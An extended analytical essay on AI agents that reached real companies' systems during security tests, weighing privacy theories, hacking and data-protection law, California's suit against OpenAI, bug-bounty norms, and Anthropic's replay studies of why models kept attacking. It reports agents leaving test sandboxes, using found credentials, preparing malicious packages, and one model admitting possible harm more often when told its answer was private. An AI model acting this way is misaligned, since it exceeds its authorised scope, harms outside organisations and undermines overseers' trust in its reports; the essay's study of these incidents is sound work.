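Solove replied to Posner's 2005 article on the day it appeared, in a post now on TeachPrivacy. He argued that Posner's reasoning would allow the government to put cameras in every home as long as only computers watched. He objected that this would give the government enormous power, invite abuse, and make people afraid to speak freely.

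Calo replies by pointing to what machines can do with the data. Suppose the police scan a psychologist's session notes with a program that finds every mention of illegal drugs and sends each patient a fine. The patients would hardly feel that their privacy was safe, even though no officer had read the notes. Chopra and White generalise the point in *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?* They argue that the agent's abilities and powers matter, and that it is irrelevant that only an artificial agent saw the data.

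Müller (2009) argues in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?* that a machine's analysis of your data leads to a breach of privacy whether or not the machine understands the data. If it does, it breaches your privacy just as a person would. If it doesn't, a person has to finish the analysis and breaches your privacy in doing so.

The second half of the dilemma fits the search programs of 2005 but not today's agents. Even one of Posner's critics granted, in Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself* (2005), that computers can't really do anything by themselves. The agents at Hugging Face read credentials, worked out what those credentials gave access to, and used them to get into further systems, without a person completing the analysis. Even if these models understand nothing, they can therefore do everything a company fears from an intruder.

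Kerr (2019) argues in *Schrödinger's Robot* that a person loses privacy when somebody or something else comes to know facts about them, and that a machine can do this without being conscious, provided it forms reliable beliefs and can act on them. Kerr claims only that such a machine reduces privacy, and leaves open whether it wrongs or harms anyone. Macnish's argument assumes a human reader, and he leaves open whether automated access violates privacy. He notes that if it does, intelligence agencies violated the privacy of everyone whose messages their software searched.

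Posner is still right about a spam filter that scans a love letter and keeps nothing. It is hard to see what the writer has lost, because the filter can't pass on what the letter said and nobody can recover it from the filter later.

Posner's argument depended on most of the data never reaching a person, but an agent's transcript keeps what the agent read. A person can open it at any time, most likely while investigating whether the agent did anything wrong. Somebody at Anthropic presumably looked at the record, or at another model's summary of it, before disclosing that the early Claude Opus 4.6 had read about one person. If only human readers count, that person's privacy was intact in January and was harmed in the summer, when the developer investigated what had happened.

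The data could also reach a model's training set. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) notes that a user can look up and remove personal data held in a memory feature, but nobody can do this for data held in a model's internal settings. A developer can delete a transcript but can't reliably find one person's address inside a trained model.

Posner's remedy might help. A developer could let staff open such transcripts only to investigate the incident, and bar their use in training. The affected party would have to trust the developer to follow these rules, much as Posner asked citizens to trust the agency.

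### The cost of responding

Reading data can cause losses even if nobody misuses the data, and identifying these losses doesn't require a theory of privacy. When a company learns that an intruder read its keys, staff stop their normal work to replace them, check logs and perhaps rebuild machines, as Hugging Face did. The company spends time and money it would otherwise have kept, which is a setback in Feinberg's sense, and the intrusion that caused it was a wrong.

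Replacing the keys was part of the harm to the company if it was a reasonable precaution at the time, even if nobody was ever going to use them. Similarly, if a burglar photographs your house key and leaves, you will change the lock, and the burglar is responsible for that trouble even if he never planned to come back. The objection that the company chose to do the work, and so harmed itself, has some force when the precautions are excessive, such as replacing every computer in the building because of one exposed password.

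The cost of responding depends less on what the agent did than on what the owner can't rule out. If a company can't tell whether an agent read one key or fifty, it can end up spending the same amount either way. Outsiders can also bear costs. Calo recounts that after criminals stole card data from the retailer TJX, the banks that had issued the cards had to reimburse customers for fraud and bore other expenses.

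Lost trust is harder to measure. Customers may leave, and partners may demand an audit before they share anything again. Citron and Solove include damaged relationships among privacy harms, whereas Calo treats the erosion of trust as a separate harm that privacy harms contribute to. Some of the loss may also be deserved. If a company left an administration page without a password, customers who leave when they hear about it are responding to a real weakness that the intruder didn't cause.

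### One key, replaced after a week

Suppose an agent prints a company's configuration file, which contains the key to the storage where the company keeps its customers' invoices. The agent never uses the key. A week later, the developer finds the key in a transcript and tells the company, which replaces it that day. Two engineers spend two days checking the storage logs and establish that nobody used the key. The company then tells its customers.

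| View | During the week | After the company learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm as a setback (Feinberg) | No harm | Harm to the company: four days of staff time |
| Wrong without harm (Ripstein) | The agent's entry wronged the company | The wrong remains |
| Risk as harm (Finkelstein) | Harm to the company, and probably to its customers | Replacing the key ends the exposure but doesn't undo the week |
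| Privacy as access | Customers lose nothing, since nobody opened an invoice | Still nothing |
| Privacy as control | Customers lose control of their invoices | Control returns |
| Subjective and objective privacy harm (Calo) | None | Subjective harm to any customer who worries |
| Wider list of privacy harms (Citron and Solove) | Customers' loss of control can count | Worry can count as well |

So the views differ on both the week when the key was exposed without the company knowing and the effect on customers. The company pays the whole cost of the response, while the customers have at most a week's exposure and some worry, which is not a loss of privacy on the access account.

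Under the access account, the agent would also have caused a loss if it had read the invoices instead of the key, at least if a machine counts as a reader.

Now suppose that the company replaces all its keys automatically every Monday, and that the developer never searches its transcripts. The old key stops working after the same week, and nobody learns that an agent had read it. The incident takes up none of the engineers' time and causes customers no worry. Under Feinberg's test and Calo's two categories, there is no harm. Anyone who still thinks the agent did something to the company or its customers has to appeal to the trespass, to a risk that never materialized, or to a week's loss of control that nobody noticed.

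## When does the law treat reading as an offence or an injury?

Criminal law comes close to Ripstein's view that a trespass is wrong whatever its effects. In the United States and the United Kingdom, a person who deliberately gets into someone else's computer and reads one file commits an offence, even if the owner loses nothing. Courts usually require a loss before they award compensation, as Feinberg would. So a company can be the victim of a crime and still have no claim for compensation.

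AI agents make both questions harder, because legislators wrote these laws with human intruders in mind.

### Reading as a crime

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986. It is an offence under the Act to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and thereby obtain information from it. The Act covers practically any computer connected to the internet. The Senate committee behind a 1996 amendment explained that obtaining information "includes merely reading it", even if nothing is copied or moved.

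The basic offence carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the intruder acted for commercial advantage or private gain, meant to further another crime or civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. A private set of test questions that took experts months to write could easily be worth that much.

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to get access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Having data displayed on a screen counts as access. The attempt is enough, so an intruder who types a stolen password and gets an error message has already committed the offence. The maximum sentence is two years.

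Several of the CFAA's other offences require damage, which the Act defines as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems. The definition doesn't include confidentiality, so an agent that reads a customer list without changing or deleting it causes no damage under this definition, however sensitive the list is.

### Loss without damage

Victims can also sue under the CFAA, and here reading can be enough, because they may claim for damage or for loss. Loss means any reasonable cost to a victim, including the cost of responding to the offence and of finding out what the intruder did. In most cases the victim must show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. (The other ways to qualify involve physical injury, medical care, public safety or certain government computers.)

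Take again the company whose storage key an agent printed and never used. Its two engineers spent two days each checking the logs. At $100 an hour, their 32 hours cost $3,200, which isn't enough. If the company also hires an outside specialist for eight hours at $300 an hour, the total is:

$3,200 + $2,400 = $5,600

The company has now passed the threshold, although the agent damaged nothing. By this route it could recover only economic losses, not compensation for worry or embarrassment. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court counted staff time as a loss, where Facebook's employees had spent more than $5,000 worth of time investigating and responding to unwanted access.

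The Supreme Court has since made the sum less certain. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He had a valid login but an improper reason for using it. The Court held that he hadn't broken the CFAA, because the Act depends on whether someone is allowed into a particular part of a computer, and he was allowed into the database. In support, it noted that the Act's definitions of damage and loss "focus on technological harms", such as the corruption of files, and are a poor fit for the misuse of information by people who are allowed to see it.

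A defendant can use that remark to argue that the cost of investigating a reading isn't a loss, because reading corrupts no files. A federal judge in California accepted a similar argument in 2024, in the social network X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. X alleged that the group had used another organisation's login to read data about X's posts on an analytics firm's servers. The judge held that X's investigation costs were not technological in nature. X had not alleged that anyone changed or deleted the data, and the servers weren't X's.

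I would not expect every court to follow that reasoning where an agent breaks into a company's own server.

The Act's definition expressly lists the cost of a "damage assessment", which includes an assessment that finds no damage. The Supreme Court was also discussing an insider with a valid login, whereas checking the machines is a typical consequence of a break-in.

California's computer-crime statute is clearer. It lets a computer's owner recover what they reasonably spent to verify whether the access altered, damaged or deleted anything, and it sets no $5,000 minimum.

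Under *Van Buren*, reading a password on a web page that is open to everyone probably breaks no access rule. A federal appeals court took that view of public web pages in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022). The agent that found Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset therefore probably broke no access rule until it tried them.

### Whose intent?

All of this assumes that the intruder meant to get in. Alston & Bird (2026), a US law firm, has no doubt that a human who knowingly did what the agents did would have committed a crime, but finds the question more complex for an AI agent. Congress made that question harder in 1986 when it replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the reading offence to spare people who enter a computer by mistake.

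A model can't be a defendant, so prosecutors would have to charge the developer or its staff. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that a company's criminal liability normally depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, and that an AI system has no intent in the conventional criminal-law sense. OpenAI's employees intended their agents to attack practice machines, and nobody has reported that any of them chose Hugging Face as a target.

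The obvious precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a self-copying program, to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He meant it to spread without drawing attention. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it copied itself regardless of the result, in case owners had set their machines to report a copy falsely. Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would make this check. Computers around the country crashed, and dealing with the worm cost individual sites between $200 and more than $53,000.

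Morris argued on appeal that the government had to prove he intended the damage. The court held that, under the law at the time, the government only had to prove he intended the unauthorised access. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Schneier asked in August why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the CFAA, and how its case differed from the Morris worm, which was also "an experiment that escaped the lab". One difference is that Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, though he misjudged the consequences. The Morris ruling would help a prosecutor who could prove intended access but not intended damage, but it is doubtful whether OpenAI intended the access. A commenter on Schneier's post made much the same point, adding that there should be a prosecution but wouldn't be one.

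In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggest a way round the problem. One CFAA offence covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a very capable model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court let a claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had unintentionally damaged a car.

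But recklessness in that offence applies only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, and Porsche did mean to send its update to its customers' cars. The offence also doesn't cover an agent that only reads, because there is no damage. A prosecutor in that case would have to charge the reading offence, for which recklessness isn't enough.

The UK has a similar gap. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act doesn't require intent directed at a particular computer or data, so it wouldn't matter that no person picked the target, but somebody must still have known that the access was unauthorised. Section 3 covers recklessness about impairing a computer or its data, but not about reading the data. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, a commentary by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, asks whether it should be an offence to recklessly or negligently release a system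 that can cause real cyber harm.

### The case for and against charges

Those who favour charges mostly argue that the developers should have foreseen the intrusion. The blogger seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, writes that it "looks exactly like a crime" and points to a paper published two months earlier about ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking. In that paper's experiments, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 of them didn't count because it had exploited weaknesses other than the assigned ones. OpenAI staff were among the paper's sixteen authors.

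This is good evidence that agents on the test improvise. It is weaker evidence that anyone expected them to attack an outside company, since finding a different vulnerability in a practice machine is very different from leaving the test. Even a foreseeable accident is normally negligence, which the reading offence doesn't cover.

In June 2026, before any of these incidents became public, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the US attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. According to Cohen and colleagues, this includes using agents to access data unlawfully when someone then uses the data for a criminal or unlawful purpose. But an order about enforcement can't change what counts as intent, and in an access-only incident there may be no later use of the data.

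The strongest case for intent would involve an employee who saw that an agent was inside someone else's system and let it continue. California alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other parties' resources. The difference between ignoring and missing the signs would matter a great deal to a criminal court, because someone who missed them was at most careless, while someone who understood them and kept the agents running might have intended the access that followed.

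Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, because a written risk analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. That seems reasonable if the analysis leads someone to fix the weakness, but it would be strange if it protected a developer that recorded the danger and went ahead anyway.

A company that sues under the CFAA must show that somebody violated the Act, so it faces the same difficulty as a prosecutor. The Act also bars civil claims for negligent software design, and a developer would probably invoke that bar if the complaint was really that it had built its model or sandbox badly.

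An ordinary negligence claim doesn't require proof of intent, but many US courts won't award purely financial losses to a stranger on that basis. Defendants may at least find it harder to blame the AI agent. Rutherford (2026), in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*, points to AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026 that bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or whether their conduct caused it.

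### Can the people in the data sue?

Customers whose records the agent read may also want compensation. To sue in a US federal court, they must have standing, which requires a concrete injury of their own. The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), which involved a credit reporting company that had wrongly marked people's files as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers.

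TransUnion had sent businesses misleading reports about 1,853 of the 8,185 class members, and the Supreme Court held that these people had suffered a concrete injury, much like defamation. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but TransUnion hadn't given those files to any business during the period in question. The Court compared them to people named in a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer, and held by five votes to four that they couldn't claim damages. A risk of future harm might support an order to stop the conduct, but not damages, unless the risk itself had caused a separate harm. For damages claims in federal court, the ruling largely rejects Finkelstein's view of risk.

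When an AI agent opens a customer's record, the customer's position is closer to that of the *TransUnion* plaintiffs whose credit files were sent to third parties. But a footnote in the case gives developers an argument. The plaintiffs had claimed that TransUnion also disclosed the files to the vendors that printed its letters, and the Court replied that the older cases generally require evidence that a document was "actually read and not merely processed". The Court was not considering AI agents, which can act on what they read, as a printing machine cannot. Still, a developer could argue in court that its model merely processed the record, which would draw on Posner's argument about machine readers.

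Appeals courts have applied *TransUnion* to data breaches. In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), hackers accessed a former employee's name and Social Security number, but the employee didn't allege that anyone had misused them. The court held that exposing the data to an unauthorised outsider was a concrete injury, analogous to the public disclosure of private facts. It also counted the time and money spent guarding against identity theft as a concrete injury. Another appeals court was stricter in *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance* (2025). It allowed damages claims from people whose driver's licence numbers appeared for sale on the dark web, but not from people whose numbers hackers had only obtained. If an agent read customers' data and nobody published it, whether the customers could claim damages might therefore depend on where in the country they sued.

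### Fear and loss of control in Europe

EU law is, in principle, more favourable to the people concerned. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them a right to compensation for "non-material" damage, such as distress, caused by an organisation's breach of its rules. They normally sue the organisation that held their data, not the intruder, but a successful hack doesn't by itself prove that the organisation's security was inadequate.

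Hackers broke into Bulgaria's tax agency and published data about millions of people. One of those people sued the agency for about €510 because she feared that somebody would misuse her data. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that such fear can count as damage, but that the national court must check that it is well founded in the circumstances (case C-340/21).

Six weeks later, the Court set a limit on this in case C-687/21. A man had bought an appliance at a German electronics shop, and staff mistakenly handed it to another customer, along with paperwork showing the buyer's name, address, employer, income and bank details. An employee got everything back within about half an hour, and nobody had looked at the papers. The Court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not enough for compensation. The facts closely resemble Macnish's story about the diary in the café,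 and the result fits his view of it.

In November 2024, by contrast, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that even a brief loss of control over personal data can count as damage, without proof of misuse or of any special fear. In that case, outsiders had matched phone numbers to Facebook profiles, and data on about 533 million users ended up on the internet. The court suggested that about €100 might be appropriate compensation for loss of control alone. At that rate, a company that exposed 10,000 customers' records would owe €1 million if all of them sued successfully.

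The two rulings can be reconciled, because Facebook's data had reached outsiders, while nobody had read the electronics shop's paperwork. An access-only incident falls between them. If logs show that the agent never opened the customers' records, the electronics case is the closer precedent. If they show that it did, or can't rule it out, a customer has a much better argument, though a court might still ask how likely anyone is to misuse a copy in a developer's transcripts.

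### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit is civil and doesn't depend on the CFAA's rules about intent. It relies on two California laws:

- The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards.
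- The public nuisance provisions deal with interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," Attorney General Bonta told reporters, according to Wells (2026) in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading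 and Endangering the Public*.

The harm described in the complaint's introduction is mostly the danger to everyone other than Hugging Face, and the cost to governments, businesses and the public of protecting themselves against "unsafe experiments". A customer who sued in federal court over that risk alone would probably lose under *TransUnion*, but a state suing in its own courts to protect the public doesn't have to show that anyone in particular has lost money or data.

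California wants orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2 defendants), a small sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled, which could make the penalties enormous for a product as popular as ChatGPT.

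OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, including detailed reports and stronger safeguards, and will keep working with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Being singled out may be a fair complaint about enforcement, but other companies' similar failures don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

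The case is at its earliest stage. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Bonta explained in his newsletter on 22 November why he had filed it. No court had ruled on the allegations by then.

Four non-profit organisations have brought a broader case under the same Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites several incidents of access to data, including one where an agent got into an Australian government healthcare database and one where another agent bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in the state of Georgia. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property themselves. California's Supreme Court held in 2023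 that an organisation can meet that test by diverting staff time and resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, so the non-profits may be able to sue over agents that never accessed their systems.

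## Does it matter that the intruder meant no harm or stopped?

Some security researchers break into other organisations' systems to help the owners by finding and reporting weaknesses. Many organisations invite this by publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy, which lists what outsiders may test and usually promises no legal action against anyone who follows the rules. If the organisation also pays for useful reports, the scheme is called a bug bounty programme. These policies are the closest thing to an agreed standard for how a well-meaning intruder should treat other people's data.

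### What human researchers may look at

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote a template policy for federal agencies in 2020, and the open-source project disclose.io offers one for companies. Many UK government departments share a standard wording of their own. Taken together, these texts ask researchers to:

1. test only the systems that the policy covers;
2. exploit a weakness only as far as necessary to confirm that it exists;
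3. view as little data as possible, and stop on meeting anything personal or confidential;
4. not use the weakness to move on to other systems;
5. report what they found as soon as possible;
6. delete any data they retrieved, under the UK wording within a month of the repair at the latest.

The fourth rule also covers credentials, since a researcher who finds a password and tries it elsewhere has moved to another system. In 2015 the researcher Wesley Wineberg found a way to run code on an Instagram server. He also found a key to the company's cloud storage and used it to get a second key, which gave access to far more, including source code. Facebook, Instagram's owner, paid him for reporting the first weakness but objected to his use of the keys. Alex Stamos, its chief security officer at the time, wrote that taking the data was unethical and did nothing to help Facebook understand the problem.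 Wineberg argued that the programme's rules hadn't forbidden what he did, and that the keys had exposed a much more serious weakness than the first.

Wineberg was probably right about how serious the keys were. But Facebook could check what its own key gave access to without anyone using it, so he could have reported the key and let the company check.

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and use what they learn primarily to make that kind of system, or the people who use it, safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it doesn't qualify. The policy applies only to federal charges, so a state can still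 prosecute and the computer's owner can still sue.

The policy therefore requires good intent, but good intent is not enough. A researcher who downloads all of a hospital's patient records to prove they are exposed has not worked in a way designed to avoid harm, even if the researcher wants to help the hospital.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, two companies disagreed publicly about whether a researcher had followed rules of this kind. Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, sells AI cybersecurity tools. It ran AI agents against Anthropic's systems under the company's bug bounty programme. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, summarises a draft of Cathedral's report seen by the *Washington Post*. According to the draft, the agents exploited flaws in other companies'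 business software and in less than 12 hours found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the chat service Anthropic's staff use.

Cathedral says it followed best practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a fuller summary in Chinese, adds that Cathedral reported its findings through the testing programme earlier that month and notified the vendors whose software it had exploited.

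Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached limited parts of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records. It said that they had not reached users' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). According to 凤凰网, Anthropic also said that:

- Cathedral had first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, without success;
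- Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic had cut off the access the same day;
- Cathedral had exaggerated what the findings implied for national security;
- Cathedral had broken the programme's rules and had not disclosed everything it did inside the systems.

The two companies could both be sincere about the "minimum", because the minimum depends on what the researcher is trying to prove. One salary record is enough to prove that a flaw opens the human resources system. Proving that an intruder could follow the staff's discussions of advanced models requires opening at least one discussion. Cathedral's draft described a serious gap between new methods of attack and the defences around America's most vulnerable technology, and one salary record would be weak evidence of that. Under CISA's template, however, the agents should have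 stopped at that record and let Anthropic work out what else they could reach. Without a count of the records the agents opened, outsiders can't tell how far they went beyond the first.

It is also unclear whether the vendors' software was an authorised target. CISA's template excludes vendors' systems, which makes sense because an organisation can't give permission to attack a product that belongs to somebody else. Anthropic's rules may differ.

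If true, the charge of incomplete disclosure matters most for Anthropic's own security, because an owner that doesn't know which files a researcher opened has to treat every file the researcher could have opened as exposed.

Neither company is neutral. People familiar with the matter told the *Post* that Cathedral wanted to highlight the security problems of leading AI developers, but Cathedral sells security tools, so it also benefits from having breached a famous company. Yildirim notes that one of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was reportedly involved in an earlier dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic has an interest in making the intrusion look small. Stamos, who had criticised Wineberg in 2015 and now works for the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the *Post*'s request. He thought that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed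 its outside software better, which can be true even if Cathedral broke the rules.

Using agents makes some of these rules harder for the researchers to follow. A person who opens a list of salaries can stop reading after the first line, but an agent usually reads everything the system returns. To delete the data it retrieved, Cathedral would also have to delete the transcripts and any copies its model provider kept.

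### Can an agent under test claim the same allowance?

The developers could say that they too were doing security research. The tests were meant to help them build safeguards, and nobody has suggested that they wanted to hurt Hugging Face or anyone else.

But the research was about the model. The companies whose servers the agents entered had not invited anyone, and the tests were not designed to find or fix flaws in those companies' systems. Nor did anyone report the intrusions promptly. Fortune (2026) reported in July that none of the organisations in Anthropic's first three incidents had noticed anything until Anthropic told them. Anthropic itself did not know about the January case for about seven months. A human researcher who found a way into a company's database and kept quiet for that long would struggle to claim good faith. The developer can still take the steps that a researcher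 should take at once, by telling the owner exactly what the agent read and deleting the copies when nobody needs them as evidence any more.

A weaker defence would be that the agent itself made an innocent mistake. To assess this defence, we have to consider separately what the agent was trying to do, whether it had reason to think it had permission, and how far it held back.

In September 2019, two human testers broke into a county courthouse in Iowa at night. The state's court administration had hired their employer, the security firm Coalfire, to test its buildings. When the alarm brought sheriff's deputies, the men produced a letter of authorisation. They went to jail anyway, because the sheriff didn't accept that the state could authorise a break-in at a building the county owned. Prosecutors dropped the charges a few months later. The men meant to help, and their letter gave them good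 reason to think they had permission. But the court administration said it had not intended or expected anyone to force a way into a building, and it and Coalfire acknowledged that they had interpreted the agreement differently. The men may have sincerely meant to help and believed they had permission, and still have gone further than their client wanted.

Anthropic found no sign in its own four incidents that any model had a goal beyond retrieving its flag. The models' stated reasoning about the systems they attacked differed, as did their reasons for stopping.

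| Model | Stated view of the systems | Why the attack ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's application stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | The model declared the company out of bounds |
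| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | The model used up its allowance of text |

Only one of the four stopped because it had concluded that it should.

The testers deserve some of the blame. None of the four prompts specified which systems the model could attack or where it could look for the flag. Human penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, normally get a written list of permitted targets, and sending them out without one is likely to cause problems.

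### What would have stopped Opus 4.7?

Anthropic used resampling to investigate what the models' behaviour depended on. The researchers cut off the stored transcript of an incident at a chosen point and let the model continue from there many times. They then edit the transcript, for example by adding a warning, and compare the new continuations with the old ones. Another language model classifies what happens in each continuation.

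For Opus 4.7, they compared four versions of the transcript:

- the original, without changes;
- one with an added domain registration record, which indicated that the company was a real business several years old;
- one in which the company's own system displayed a notice that access was not permitted;
- one with a message from the operator, the party running the test, that prohibited access.

| Version | Only read | Wrote, scanned or tried to bypass access controls | Neither |
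| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 47.9% | 20.8% | 31.3% |
| Proof that the company is real | 50.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Notice that access is barred | 20.8% | 2.1% | 77.1% |
| Operator's prohibition | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Signs that the model lacked permission had a large effect. Evidence that the company was real made little difference, which the researchers had expected because the model had already noted that the website and its users were real.

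Opus 4.7 seems to have acted on a belief that it had permission, but its grounds for that belief were poor. It inferred permission from being able to reach the website and from the company's name, which nearly matched the one in the exercise. When the researchers interrupted the replay to ask whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time and was otherwise unsure. When they asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 25% that the system belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. A human tester with that much doubt would be expected to call to check.

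The model's reasoning questioned ownership or permission unprompted in only 1.5% of replays of key moments. When the researchers asked who had granted permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model's answers always acknowledged that it did not. The two men in Iowa, by contrast, at least had a letter they could cite. The researchers' question was leading, though, and Anthropic warns that the wording of such questions affects the answers.

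The notice also cut writing, scanning and bypass attempts to a tenth of their original rate, but reading on its own fell by only a little more than half. In almost all the continuations where the model still acted on the company's system, it only read. Some of this reading may have been harmless, because the category includes public web pages as well as users' data. But if real agents react the same way, warning notices will prevent many intrusions and turn some others into access-only incidents.

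These percentages are imprecise and may not generalize. Anthropic doesn't give the number of continuations, but every figure in the table fits 48 per version. If that is right, the 2.1% is a single continuation, and the zero for the operator's prohibition is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The drop from 69% to 23% in all activity after the notice is too large to be chance. But all the continuations come from one transcript, the most aggressive of the four Opus 4.7 runs, and start after the model has spent more than 1,800 actions on attacks. The model might behave better or worse if it met the same company at the beginning of a run.

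The operator's prohibition may also become less effective as a test goes on. In a similar experiment with Mythos 5, researchers added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when it had just read the reminder, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since. Opus 4.7 and the internal model showed the same pattern. An instruction at the start of a 30-hour test could therefore be much less effective than the 0% in the table suggests.

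The defence of innocent mistake fits Mythos 5 less well. When it was about to commit to publishing its malicious package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of continuations that acknowledged a possibly real target from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went ahead stayed at about 45%. It reliably dropped its original plan only when the output included an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then 22% of the continuations looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

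It is also unclear how much weight the model's stated belief deserves. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time, labelled 79% of them as signs of a real system, but the model labelled only about 1% that way in its reasoning during the incident. The model was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when told that its answer would be private (27% against 13%). An investigator would stop relying on a human employee's account if it changed like that depending on who was listening.

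### The model that stopped

In July, the internal research model looked like the reassuring case because, according to Fortune, it stopped after concluding on its own that the system it had broken into wasn't part of the exercise.

Anthropic then replayed the transcript from the moment when the model recognised the company, and let it take up to ten more actions. The model backed off in 5.5% of the replays, and in none when researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one. It backed off every time when they began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and in 14% of replays when they used a neutral opening. So the model would back off if it was certain that the company was real, but it seldom reached that conclusion by itself.

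The 5.5% covers only ten actions, and a model that goes on longer has more chances to stop. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance, the probability of having stopped after 100 actions would be:

1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%

If the decisions are not independent, and a model that has explained away the evidence once keeps doing so, it might never stop the intrusion. Anthropic doesn't know how independent the decisions are. The replays also rely on a Claude model to make up the responses from the company's system, and unconvincing responses could make the model being tested less likely to treat the company as real.

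Even a model that reliably stopped at this point would have stopped late. The internal model began breaking into its neighbours' systems at action 772 and called off the attack at action 1,238, after it had downloaded files and left its remote-control script behind. CISA's template would have required it to stop at the first sensitive file.

Giving the model permission to stop worked much better. In another replay, researchers told the model it could end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. It gave up every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but its command for giving up didn't work, so whether an agent stops can depend on whether someone has tested that command.

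Whether an AI system stops also depends on the model. At the point where the internal model had originally stopped, the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 backed off in about 14% of replays, and most of the other models tested never did.

### What the owner still has to do

Good intent reduces blame, and it usually makes later misuse less likely. Misuse of the storage key in the earlier example would cost its owner $2 million. If a well-meaning developer has a copy in its transcripts, the chance of misuse might be one in 1,000, for an expected loss of $2,000. If a criminal has a copy, the chance might be one in 20, for an expected loss of $100,000. But the owner should replace the key in both cases if doing so costs a few hundred dollars in staff time.

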